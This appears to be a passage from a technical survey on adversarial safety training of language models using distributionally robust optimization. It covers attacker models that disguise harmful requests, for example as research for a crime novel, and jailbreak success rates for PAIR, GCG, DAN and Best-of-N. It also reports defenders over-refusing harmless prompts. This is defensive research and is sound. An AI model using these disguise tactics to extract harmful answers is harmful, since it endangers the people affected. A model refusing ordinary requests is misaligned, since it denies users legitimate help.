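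The adversary's own training needed two changes. Enforcing the KL limit exactly is intractable for a neural network, so Michel and colleagues replaced the limit with a fixed price τ. The adversary's best distribution is then approximately the exponentially weighted one from the previous section, q* ∝ p exp(ℓ/τ). They also reversed the direction of the divergence that the adversary minimizes, from KL(q_ψ, q*) to KL(q*, q_ψ), because the original direction gives noisy gradients and requires the unknown density p. The resulting loss for the adversary is

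$$-\frac{1}{Z}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta;x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\Big]$$

This is ordinary language-model training on real examples, with exponentially more weight on the ones the classifier gets wrong. Michel and colleagues call the reversal a rather crude approximation, but it helped in a toy problem. The problem had two groups of points, one 50 times as common as the other, and a linear classifier that could not fit both. Accuracy on the worse group was about 50% with average-loss training and no better with an unconstrained adversary, whose training diverged. An explicit KL limit raised it to 58%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. The relaxed and reversed version reached 64%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point.

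Reweighting also let the method work with a poor generator. In a movie-review task with a misleading cue, Michel and colleagues replaced the adversary with a smaller network that was much worse at predicting text (a perplexity of 227, compared with 50). Accuracy on the worst group was 44% with the weak adversary, 35% with the strong one and 2% with average-loss training. The results varied too much between runs to show that the weak adversary was better, but it was clearly good enough. However, reweighting still gives no weight to texts missing from the training data. A later version of the method, in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021), learns the weights directly and still uses only real data.

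Attackers in safety training do the opposite, and the defender learns from the prompts they generate. This is less risky now partly because the attacker writes only the prompt and a judge scores the defender's response, so the attacker can't mislabel an example. Current language models also write far more realistic text than those available in 2021.

### The attacker's best strategy

Let s be a seed prompt and q(x | s) the probability that the attacker rewrites it as x. The reference attacker, with probabilities p_ref(x | s), is usually the same model before training. If r(s, x) is the reward for a rewritten prompt and β the price of divergence, the attacker maximizes

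$$J(q)=\sum_x q(x\,|\,s)\,r(s,x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x q(x\,|\,s)\log\frac{q(x\,|\,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\,|\,s)}$$

This is the KL adversary's problem from the previous section, with β in place of the temperature τ, so the solution has the same form:

$$q^*(x\,|\,s)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\,|\,s)\,e^{r(s,x)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{x}p_{\text{ref}}(x\,|\,s)\,e^{r(s,x)/\beta}$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to statistical physics and control theory, and says researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

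A short proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives, also measures how far an imperfect attacker falls short. Taking logarithms of q* and rearranging gives r = β(log q* − log p_ref + log Z). Substituting this into J cancels the p_ref terms and leaves

$$J(q)=\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\,\text{KL}(q,q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q = q*. So q* is the unique best strategy, and any other strategy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from q*.

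When the reward is the defender's loss, the best strategy q* is the worst case in a KL ball around the reference attacker. The ball's radius R is the KL divergence of q* from the reference attacker. Any other attacker in the ball has a penalty no larger than that of q*, so if its prompts caused a higher expected loss, it would also have a higher J. That is impossible because q* maximizes J. R depends on β and the current losses, so the developer doesn't choose it directly. A lower β gives a larger ball.

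### Three phrasings of one request

Suppose the reference attacker has three ways to phrase a harmful request. It asks plainly 90% of the time, rewords the request slightly 9% of the time and disguises it 1% of the time. The defender's losses on the three phrasings are 0, 1 and 5.

At β = 1, the products of probability and exp(loss) are 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 = 0.245 and 0.01 × 148.4 = 1.484. Dividing each by their sum, 2.63, gives the attacker's probabilities.

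| | Loss | Reference | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.34 | about 0 |
| Slight rewording | 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| Disguised request | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.56 | about 1 |
| Expected loss | | 0.14 | 0.24 | 2.92 | 5.00 |
| KL radius | | 0 | 0.01 | 1.95 | 4.61 |

At β = 5, the attacker hardly differs from the reference. At β = 1, it disguises the request more than half the time, and at β = 0.1 it almost always does.

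Michel and colleagues interpret such radii by considering an adversary that keeps only a fraction α of the data and leaves the proportions within it unchanged. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the original. A radius of 1.95 therefore lets the attacker use only a chosen set of phrasings, provided they together make up at least 14% of the reference's output. A radius of 0.01 lets it discard only about 1% of that output.

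The same β can produce very different radii. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the case in which the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the reference attacker succeeds with probability A, the best attacker's success rate is

$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

A 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

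In joint training A falls as the defender improves, so the attack weakens if β stays fixed. For example, a β that raises the reference attacker's success rate from 10% to 90% gives the best attacker a rate of 45% when the reference rate has dropped to 1%, and only 7.5% when it has dropped to 0.1%. The KL radius shrinks from 1.76 to 1.39 and then to 0.25. A developer who wants to keep the attack strong has to lower β during training.

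### What stays outside the set

The attacker chooses the wording of each request, but the developer's seed collection determines how often it comes up. The objective separates into one problem per seed, so the attacker cannot shift toward seeds that the defender handles badly, however large the reward. The ambiguity set is therefore a ball containing only distributions over seeds and phrasings in which every seed keeps its original frequency.

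Suppose half the seeds are the request in the table and the other half are a request that the defender handles perfectly in every phrasing. At β = 1, a KL adversary that could also move weight between seeds would put 72% of the weight on the first request, but the attacker can't do this and leaves it at 50%. An attacker that starts from seeds therefore doesn't replace hard-example weighting across topics, and a developer who wants both has to reweight the seeds separately. Some attackers don't use seeds, such as the one in *Active Attacks* (2025), which writes whole prompts from scratch and can drift toward whichever topics succeed.

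The set also excludes phrasings that the reference attacker never produces. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so phrasings are usually rare rather than impossible. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best attacker can multiply a phrasing's probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A phrasing that the reference would use once in a billion attempts then appears at most about once in 45,000. If the defender fails badly on requests in a language that the reference attacker almost never writes, training will hardly ever include a prompt that exposes the failure.

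The choice of reference attacker therefore matters as much as β. AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, prompts its attacker to be creative and try unconventional approaches, which shifts the centre of the ball before any training. The safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks, so the Llama experiments used a version with its safety training removed. The KL penalty also keeps the attacker's output close to readable text. AdvGame deliberately excludes the meaningless character strings that some automated attacks produce, on the grounds that filters for improbable text can catch them.

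The faithfulness judge shrinks the set further by rejecting rewritten prompts that no longer ask for what the seed asked. AdvGame gives an unfaithful prompt a reward of minus infinity, so exp(r/β) is zero and the prompt drops out of the set. If the judge wrongly rejected the disguised request in the table, the attacker's probabilities at β = 1 would be 0.79 and 0.21 for the other two phrasings. The worst-case loss would fall from 2.92 to 0.21, although the defender would be as vulnerable as before. Such errors are worrying because a heavily disguised request is more likely both to defeat the defender and to be misjudged.

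### What a trained attacker actually reaches

The ball describes the best possible attacker. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such an attacker gives some probability to every output the reference can produce. It concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model repeats a few outputs. But this probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.1, the two milder phrasings in the table have a combined probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the defender would never see them.

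Having more than one successful phrasing doesn't solve the problem, because real models only approximate q*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty, weighted by β, can only counteract. Suppose the reference attacker succeeds 10% of the time, with its successes spread evenly over 1,000 phrasings. One trained attacker uses all 1,000 equally often and succeeds 90% of the time. Another repeats just one of them and always succeeds. Their KL divergences from the reference are about 1.8 and 9.2. Each attacker's score is its success rate minus β times its divergence. At β = 0.1, the varied attacker scores 0.72 and the repetitive one 0.08. At β = 0.01, they score 0.88 and 0.91, so training favours the repetitive attacker.

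Dymetman describes this mechanism. As β approaches zero, the ideal solution for yes-or-no rewards is the reference model restricted to its successes, with their relative frequencies unchanged. A network may be unable to represent that distribution but can easily memorize one successful output. In Dymetman's toy example, 9 of the 27 possible sequences were successes, and the model was too simple to represent the ideal solution. The model put 97% of its probability on three sequences at β = 0.2, and on a single sequence at β = 0.1. The ideal solution gives about 49% of its probability to six sequences that the model had dropped. A different training objective brought the same model much closer to the ideal distribution, so its limited capacity was only part of the cause.

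Attackers trained on real language models produce similarly repetitive prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prints samples from three versions of an attacker for one request about identity theft. Two versions almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The third, trained with a term that rewards variety, switched between settings such as a documentary and a training course, but still used a fictional or professional pretext every time. A defender trained against such prompts learns about one kind of disguise, even if the wording varies.

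One response is to change the attacker's objective. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the three phrasings would have probabilities of 0, 17% and 83%, and two equally successful phrasings would always be equally likely. These probabilities match the chi-square weights from the previous section, rather than KL weights, when the threshold η is zero and all prompts start out equally likely. A reward-proportional attacker therefore samples from the worst-case distribution in a chi-square ball around a uniform distribution.

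Training time also limits the attacker. AdvGame's judge compares the results of two prompts instead of scoring each one, and the method assumes that the difference between their rewards is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. At AdvGame's setting of β = 0.1, if one phrasing wins 90% of its comparisons with another, the best attacker multiplies its frequency relative to the other by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Even a 60% win rate gives a factor of 58. The ball is therefore enormous in theory, but training ran for at most 1,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and two rewritten prompts per seed, or about 64,000 prompts in all. With so few prompts, the set that the defender faces depends more on what the attacker happens to find than on β.

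### When the attacker's reward is not the defender's loss

So far the attacker's reward has been the defender's loss. AdvGame breaks this link on purpose. Each seed s has a class c, harmful or benign. The attacker q rewrites the seed as x, and the defender π responds with y. Each model maximizes its own expected reward minus β times its average divergence from its own reference model:

$$\text{attacker:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{att}}(c,s,x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(q,q_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

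$$\text{defender:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

On a harmful seed, the defender is rewarded for deflecting, which means offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to comply. On a benign seed, the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker for getting it to deflect. The attacker is therefore trained to elicit both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

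The attacker's and defender's rewards aren't opposites, because a response can be bad without being what the attacker wants. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, a prompt that made the defender produce gibberish would count as a success. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that this would make the attacker's task too easy and leave the defender without practice against real attacks. The argument is plausible, but the paper's ablations don't test it separately. They vary the judge, the training objective and whether the attacker trains. The comparison with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method with opposite rewards, also changes whether the attacker and defender share parameters.

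The attacker therefore no longer finds the defender's worst case, which DRO requires. Suppose the reference attacker is equally likely to use either of two prompts. One always produces gibberish, which gives the defender a loss of 1 and the attacker a reward of 0. The other draws a harmful answer half the time, so the expected loss and reward are both 0.5. At β = 0.1, a true DRO adversary would use the first prompt 99.3% of the time, and the defender's expected loss would be close to 1. AdvGame's attacker would use the second prompt 99.3% of the time, and the expected loss would be about 0.5. The loss under AdvGame's attacker is therefore not an upper bound on the loss over the KL ball. If only harmful compliance matters, the attacker does find the worst case on harmful seeds, but the defender is then minimizing a different loss from the one the attacker maximizes.

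The AdvGame defender's best responses depend on how often the attacker uses each prompt, because the defender sees only the rewritten prompt and not the seed or its class. The attacker makes harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful, so similar prompts can come from both classes. The best response to such a prompt depends on how often each class produces it. AdvGame's analysis assumes an ideal defender that knows the seed and its class and can choose its response to every prompt separately. That defender's best responses would be the same however often the attacker used each prompt, as with the risk measures that Horwitz and colleagues studied. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* suggests that the Llama attacker produced too narrow a range of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, which would help explain why the Llama defender refused more harmless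 prompts.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Another kind of adversary changes the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model) rather than its words. Because embeddings are continuous, the adversary can use gradient steps to find a change that raises the loss, without an attacker model. The resulting ambiguity set is a transport ball of the Wasserstein type introduced in the previous section.

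Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, show why. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of changing an example z₀ into z. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. If the adversary pays a price γ per unit of distance from the data distribution p, then

$$\max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\ell(\theta;z)]-\gamma\,W(q,p)\Big\}=\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim p}\Big[\max_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]$$

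The left side is a search over whole distributions. On the right, the adversary moves each example separately to wherever the extra loss most exceeds the penalty for moving it.

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, the cost is the squared distance moved, and γ = 1. The first prompt's loss starts at 0 and rises by 1 per unit of distance, and the second's starts at 2 and rises by 3. The adversary moves the first prompt by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, which raises the losses to 0.5 and 6.5 and the mean from 1 to 3.5. Each prompt still has half the weight. A KL adversary would leave the prompts in place and shift weight to the second, so no loss would exceed 2.

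Adversarial training more often gives every example the same maximum change, ε. This corresponds to a cost function that is zero for changes up to ε and infinite beyond it. Under the penalty form, examples instead share a budget, so the adversary can use most of it on the prompts whose loss rises fastest.

The penalty form comes with a guarantee if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough. Each example's problem then has a single peak that gradient steps can find, and Sinha and colleagues can compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as average-loss training. The guarantee covers only small to moderate changes, and safety training can use much larger ones. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the maximum change to infinity, to have one less setting to tune, so only the number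 of gradient steps limits the attack. The resulting set contains whatever those steps can reach and can't be described by a fixed ball.

A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no actual token, so the set contains inputs that nobody could type. It can also miss simple rewordings, since translating a request changes nearly every token and may put it far from the original. Hu and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models still fail when a user translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training prompts that cover too little of natural language. A stronger search around each prompt can't fix that, so they apply the perturbations to a wider range of generated prompts.

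### Sets defined by samples

A KL ball around a reference attacker requires the probability that the reference gives to each prompt. A developer can't get these probabilities from a model that returns only text, or from a collection of attacks written by people. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define a set that needs only samples. In the notation used here, with the seed s as the context, their worst case is

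$$\max_{\psi:\ S(q_\psi(\cdot|s),\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s))\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\psi(\cdot|s)}\big[\ell(\theta;x)\big]$$

S is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance that a developer can estimate from two batches of samples. The worst-case distribution must be one that the chosen generator can produce, and it must lie within ρ of the reference samples. An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the distance, so it may include outputs that no realistic generator would produce. Parametric DRO restricts the adversary similarly but needs likelihoods to measure the distance. The limit ρ applies separately in each context, whereas a KL penalty with a single β gives a radius that differs from seed to seed and is larger where the losses vary more.

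An ambiguity set based on a transport distance would be useful for prompts because the distance can stay small when the attacker writes a prompt that is absent from the reference distribution, provided it resembles one of the samples. The set could then be centred on a collection of real jailbreaks, and the attacker could write new ones similar to them without incurring an infinite penalty.

Applying this method to prompts is difficult for two reasons. The developer needs a distance between prompts that reflects their meaning, as with any transport ball. The training procedure also passes gradients through the generator's outputs, which is straightforward for numbers but not for discrete tokens. Zhang, Li and Jin tested the method on inventory decisions and on navigation among pedestrians, but not on text. In the navigation tests, it halved collisions compared with decisions made by assuming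 the original generator was accurate. They note that their search for the worst case generally finds only an approximate stationary point, so the loss it finds may be lower than the true worst case in the set, as with a trained attacker.

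## What happened when models were trained against generated prompts?

Researchers have trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters against generated prompts in at least three defences. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. AdvGame trains a separate model for each role. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) samples prompts from a diffusion language model instead of training an attacker, and then perturbs the prompts' embeddings. A diffusion language model can fill in missing parts of a text in any order.

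Tests of these defences share several public prompt collections. HarmBench includes jailbreaks that earlier attack methods produced against other models. WildJailbreak contains synthetic jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts in the same elaborate style. DAN prompts ask the model to adopt a persona without restrictions. XSTest has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. These lists are fixed, whereas adaptive attacks search for new prompts that defeat the model under test. Of these attacks, PAIR and TAP produce readable text, while GCG produces meaningless strings.

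### What an equilibrium would guarantee

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied Self-RedTeam to three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B, and a copy of that Llama model without its safety training. The paper used 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. Each model rewrote half of the requests as attacker and responded to all of them as defender. The WildGuard classifier judged whether each prompt and response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The attacker's reward was the negative of the defender's, apart from small terms for correct formatting and for preserving the intent of the request.

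The method's theoretical basis is a theorem about a simplified version of this game. An unsafe response earns the defender −1, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a refusal earns 0. Under the theorem, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could limit the defender's reward to −1 by sending only that prompt, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. But the defender could then raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything, so the two strategies were not an equilibrium.

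This attacker can send any prompt, so its ambiguity set contains every prompt distribution, far more than any trained attacker covers. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't rule out harmful responses that the reward model mistakenly rates as safe.

The proof assumes the defender always gives the same response to a prompt, but language models sample their responses. If the defender samples, the same argument shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that earned 1 on half its responses to a prompt and −1 on the other half would meet this condition.

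The actual rewards also differ from those in the theorem. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmful, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. If the two amounts are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge has labelled harmless earns 0, the same as refusing that prompt, so a reward of 0 no longer implies a safe response. This could matter for well-disguised requests, which the judge is most likely to mislabel. However, the attacker loses reward when its prompt's label no longer matches the seed's.

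### Results for the two attacker methods

In Liu and colleagues' tests, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On HarmBench's jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 27.8% to 16.1% for Qwen and from 25.9% to 14.4% for Llama. Adaptive attacks remained effective. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, but X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several conversation turns, still succeeded on 80% of 50 harmful requests, compared with 88% before training.

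*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two of the same models. AdvGame also started from WildJailbreak's plain requests, but it used larger judges (Qwen2.5-32B for Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama for Llama). Its attacker's reward is also not the negative of the defender's. GPT-4o scored the results on the fixed lists.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
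|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success (%)** | | | | | | |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| **Compliance with harmless prompts (%)** | | | | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
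| XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame was much better than Self-RedTeam against every readable attack, with only a small loss of compliance. It had no advantage against GCG, which is consistent with the exclusion of meaningless strings from its training. General ability held up fairly well. Qwen's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, while its score on the reasoning test BBH fell from 68.1 to 64.5.

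The Llama results are less encouraging. The AdvGame model refused or deflected about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts but became more willing to answer XSTest's. XSTest tests for refusals triggered by alarming words, and WildJailbreak for refusals triggered by a jailbreak-like structure. The model may have learned to avoid answering elaborate prompts in general, because its attacker produced too few harmless ones. DAN prompts still worked 42% of the time. Three other defences brought that figure to 1% or less on the closely related Llama-3-8B, though the defended models complied with fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts (between 11% and 68%).

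The comparison with Self-RedTeam is more reliable for Qwen than for Llama. For Qwen, the AdvGame team tested the released Self-RedTeam weights, but for Llama they trained their own copy from the public code. That copy complied with 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own Self-RedTeam model. The two papers' scores differ even for the original Llama, which complied with 92.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts in one and 84.4% in the other, so only differences within a paper are safe to interpret.

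### How much does training the attacker add?

Training an attacker against a fixed defender does little to encourage varied prompts, because a phrasing that works once will keep working. Liu and colleagues trained such an attacker and had GPT-4o sort its prompts into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the prompts. The attacker kept asking for disinformation campaigns even when the seed prompt was about something else, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's intent. When the defender trained too, no tactic exceeded 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 when only the attacker trained. Joint training therefore reduced the collapse described in the previous section, but the attacker still used a narrow range of tactics.

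More varied attacks don't necessarily produce a safer defender. In Self-RedTeam, each role normally writes private reasoning before its prompt or response. Training without this reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, but on Qwen2.5-14B the resulting defender did about as well as the one trained with it. On HarmBench, attack success was 3.1% for the defender trained without reasoning and 4.6% for the one trained with it. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 30.8% without reasoning and 27.2% with it.

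A more direct test is to train the defender on fixed prompts instead. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave attack success of 13.2% on HarmBench and 59.4% on WildJailbreak, while self-play gave 7.6% and 31.8%. But both methods made the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the final version of Self-RedTeam adds supervised training on the model's own earlier answers to harmless prompts. When both methods included this training, the benefit of self-play shrank. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 48.9% with self-play and 56.6% with fixed prompts, and on HarmBench the two were nearly equal, at 16.1% and 15.9%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The remaining benefit was largest on WildJailbreak, which had supplied the seeds.

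AdvGame's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, more cleanly isolate the effect of the attacker's training. In one, the attacker learns only to produce correctly formatted output, not to defeat the defender. The figures are attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker fixed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
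| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models generate the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| No AdvGame training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on an adversary that adapts to the defender. With a fixed attacker, the prompt distribution hardly changes during training, so the defender is trained on the average loss over generated prompts. This alone achieved 98% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Training the attacker still halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak.

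The other two changes hurt performance more. When AdvGame's judge scored each response separately instead of comparing pairs, training rewards rose while test results got worse, which suggests that the models were exploiting errors in the scores. AdvGame normally generates prompts and responses with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes in strategy. Using the current weights instead removed much of the benefit.

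However, averaging doesn't always help. In a variant of AdvGame that used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged generators raised attack success on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%. The details of the optimization can therefore matter more than whether the attacker learns.

### Sampling prompts from harmful answers

DAT generates its prompts with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which predicts what follows a prompt, a diffusion model represents the prompt and response together, so it can start from a harmful answer and fill in prompts likely to have come before it. Hu and colleagues argue that prompts found this way tend to work on many models, because different models learn from much the same text.

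They identify two reasons why a model can do well in adversarial training and still fail in use. Let R be the average loss over natural prompts that accompany harmful answers, with each prompt's embeddings perturbed in the worst possible way. Let R_train be the same quantity over the training prompts, and R̂_train the loss that a limited number of gradient steps actually finds. Then

$$R-\hat R_{\text{train}}=\underbrace{\big(R-R_{\text{train}}\big)}_{\text{poor coverage of prompts}}+\underbrace{\big(R_{\text{train}}-\hat R_{\text{train}}\big)}_{\text{weak local optimization}}$$

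More gradient steps can shrink the second term but not the first, which is why translated requests can still defeat adversarially trained models.

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the coverage term when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. Let q(x | y) be the true distribution of prompts x that accompany a harmful answer y, and p(x | y) the diffusion model's version. The total variation distance between the two, written TV, is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of prompts. If this distance, averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε, then

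$$|R-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where R_diff is the worst-perturbation loss averaged over the diffusion model's prompts. The proof uses a standard fact: the average of a quantity between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M times the total variation distance between two distributions. Applying this to each harmful answer and averaging gives the result.

For example, if a tenth of the real prompts are translations and the diffusion model never generates any, ε is at least 0.1. With M = 1, meaning losses range from −1 to 1, the bound is then at least 0.2.

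The theorem depends on conditions that are hard to check or that the training procedure doesn't meet. Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, so nobody can measure ε. The bound also assumes that the harmful answers are sampled from all those in natural text, whereas training used answers for 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The training loss is a difference of log probabilities, which is unbounded unless the developer clips it.

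The filtering step causes the largest discrepancy. For each behaviour, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts, tried them on the original model, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses. This is close to CVaR at α = 0.016, with the selection made before training as in Gupta and colleagues' method. The total variation distance between the 16 selected prompts and the full 1,000 is 0.984. Even with a perfect diffusion model, the bound for the filtered prompts would be about 1.97M, barely below the 2M maximum possible difference between the two losses. The bound explains why coverage matters but gives almost no guarantee for the method as they ran it.

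### Wider coverage or a harder search

DAT's experiments separate the two sources of error by including one model trained only with perturbed embeddings on existing prompts and another trained only on the diffusion model's prompts. Hu and colleagues tested each on 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench. The Inpainting attack uses the same kind of diffusion sampling as DAT's training, and the Best-of-N attack randomly changes a prompt's characters and words. An attack on a behaviour counts as successful if any of its attempts works. The figures are for Llama-3-8B.

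| Training | Inpainting | Best-of-N | GCG | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 39% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed embeddings only | 88% | 0% | 4% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 23% | 88% | 20% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 32% | 0% | 8% | 36% | 46.4% |

Used alone, perturbing embeddings and training on generated prompts each left the model vulnerable to at least one attack on 88% of behaviours. Combining them reduced this to 36%. The perturbations protected the model against small changes to familiar prompts, and the generated prompts protected it against natural requests it hadn't seen.

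Searching harder around existing prompts improved coverage much less than DAT did. MixAT-GCG, a defence that adds GCG attacks to the embedding perturbations, failed against 77% of the inpainting attacks on Llama and 75% on Qwen2.5-14B. Perturbing embeddings alone failed against 88% and 92%, and DAT failed against 32% and 14%.

These results favour DAT somewhat, since inpainting resembles its training data. Against the other attacks on Llama, DAT was no better overall than perturbed embeddings alone. GCG succeeded 8% of the time against DAT and 4% against perturbed embeddings alone, while PAIR succeeded 8% and 13% of the time. With 100 behaviours, such differences could easily be chance. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT did better than perturbed embeddings alone against PAIR (0% vs. 14%) and Best-of-N (2% vs. 11%). However, its compliance on XSTest was 46.4%, compared with 54.4% for perturbed embeddings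 alone and 74.8% for the original model. The attack suite also leaves out translated and past-tense requests, although failures on such requests motivated the method.

Adding prompts helped only when they were effective at drawing a harmful response. In a separate comparison on Llama at similar levels of compliance, 22% of inpainting attacks succeeded after training on the best 16 prompts per behaviour, compared with 61% after training on the worst 16 of the 1,000. Training on a single prompt per behaviour, chosen for its effectiveness, reduced the rate to 54%.

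DAT's results and AdvGame's fixed-attacker ablation both suggest that developers should widen the range of effective prompts before building a stronger adversary. Against readable attacks, the wider range brought most of the improvement, and continuing to train the attacker added less. Training on rewritten requests gives a model little preparation for attacks that make small or meaningless changes to the text. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time against both AdvGame models. Best-of-N broke the model trained only on diffusion prompts on 88 of 100 behaviours, a number that fell when perturbed embeddings were added.

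## Does weighting hard prompts work better than averaging?

WARDEN, from Zhang and colleagues' *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changes only how training combines the per-prompt losses, so it is the most direct test of whether extra weight on hard prompts helps. It lowered attack success in nearly every comparison, but only two of the reductions were large, and one of those came with a sharp rise in failures on harmless requests. There are also theoretical reasons to expect weights to make little difference, although they apply only partly to short fine-tuning runs.

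### What WARDEN changes

WARDEN builds on three existing methods that perturb a prompt's embeddings during training. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) teaches the model to prefer a safe response to a harmful one despite the perturbation, and adds a loss on ordinary helpful data. Continuous adversarial preference optimization (CAPO) uses a different loss and no helpful data. MixAT also attacks the wording of the prompts. All three average the adversarial losses in each minibatch. WARDEN keeps the attacks, the optimizer and the length of training, and replaces the average of the B losses with

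$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\}$$

This is the dual form of the KL ball described earlier, with λ + κ as the temperature. If the base method includes a loss on helpful data, WARDEN adds that loss separately, without reweighting it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed λ, a learned λ and a re-solved λ. The learned λ starts at 5 and takes a small gradient step with each model update. The re-solved version finds the best λ for each minibatch by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing it.

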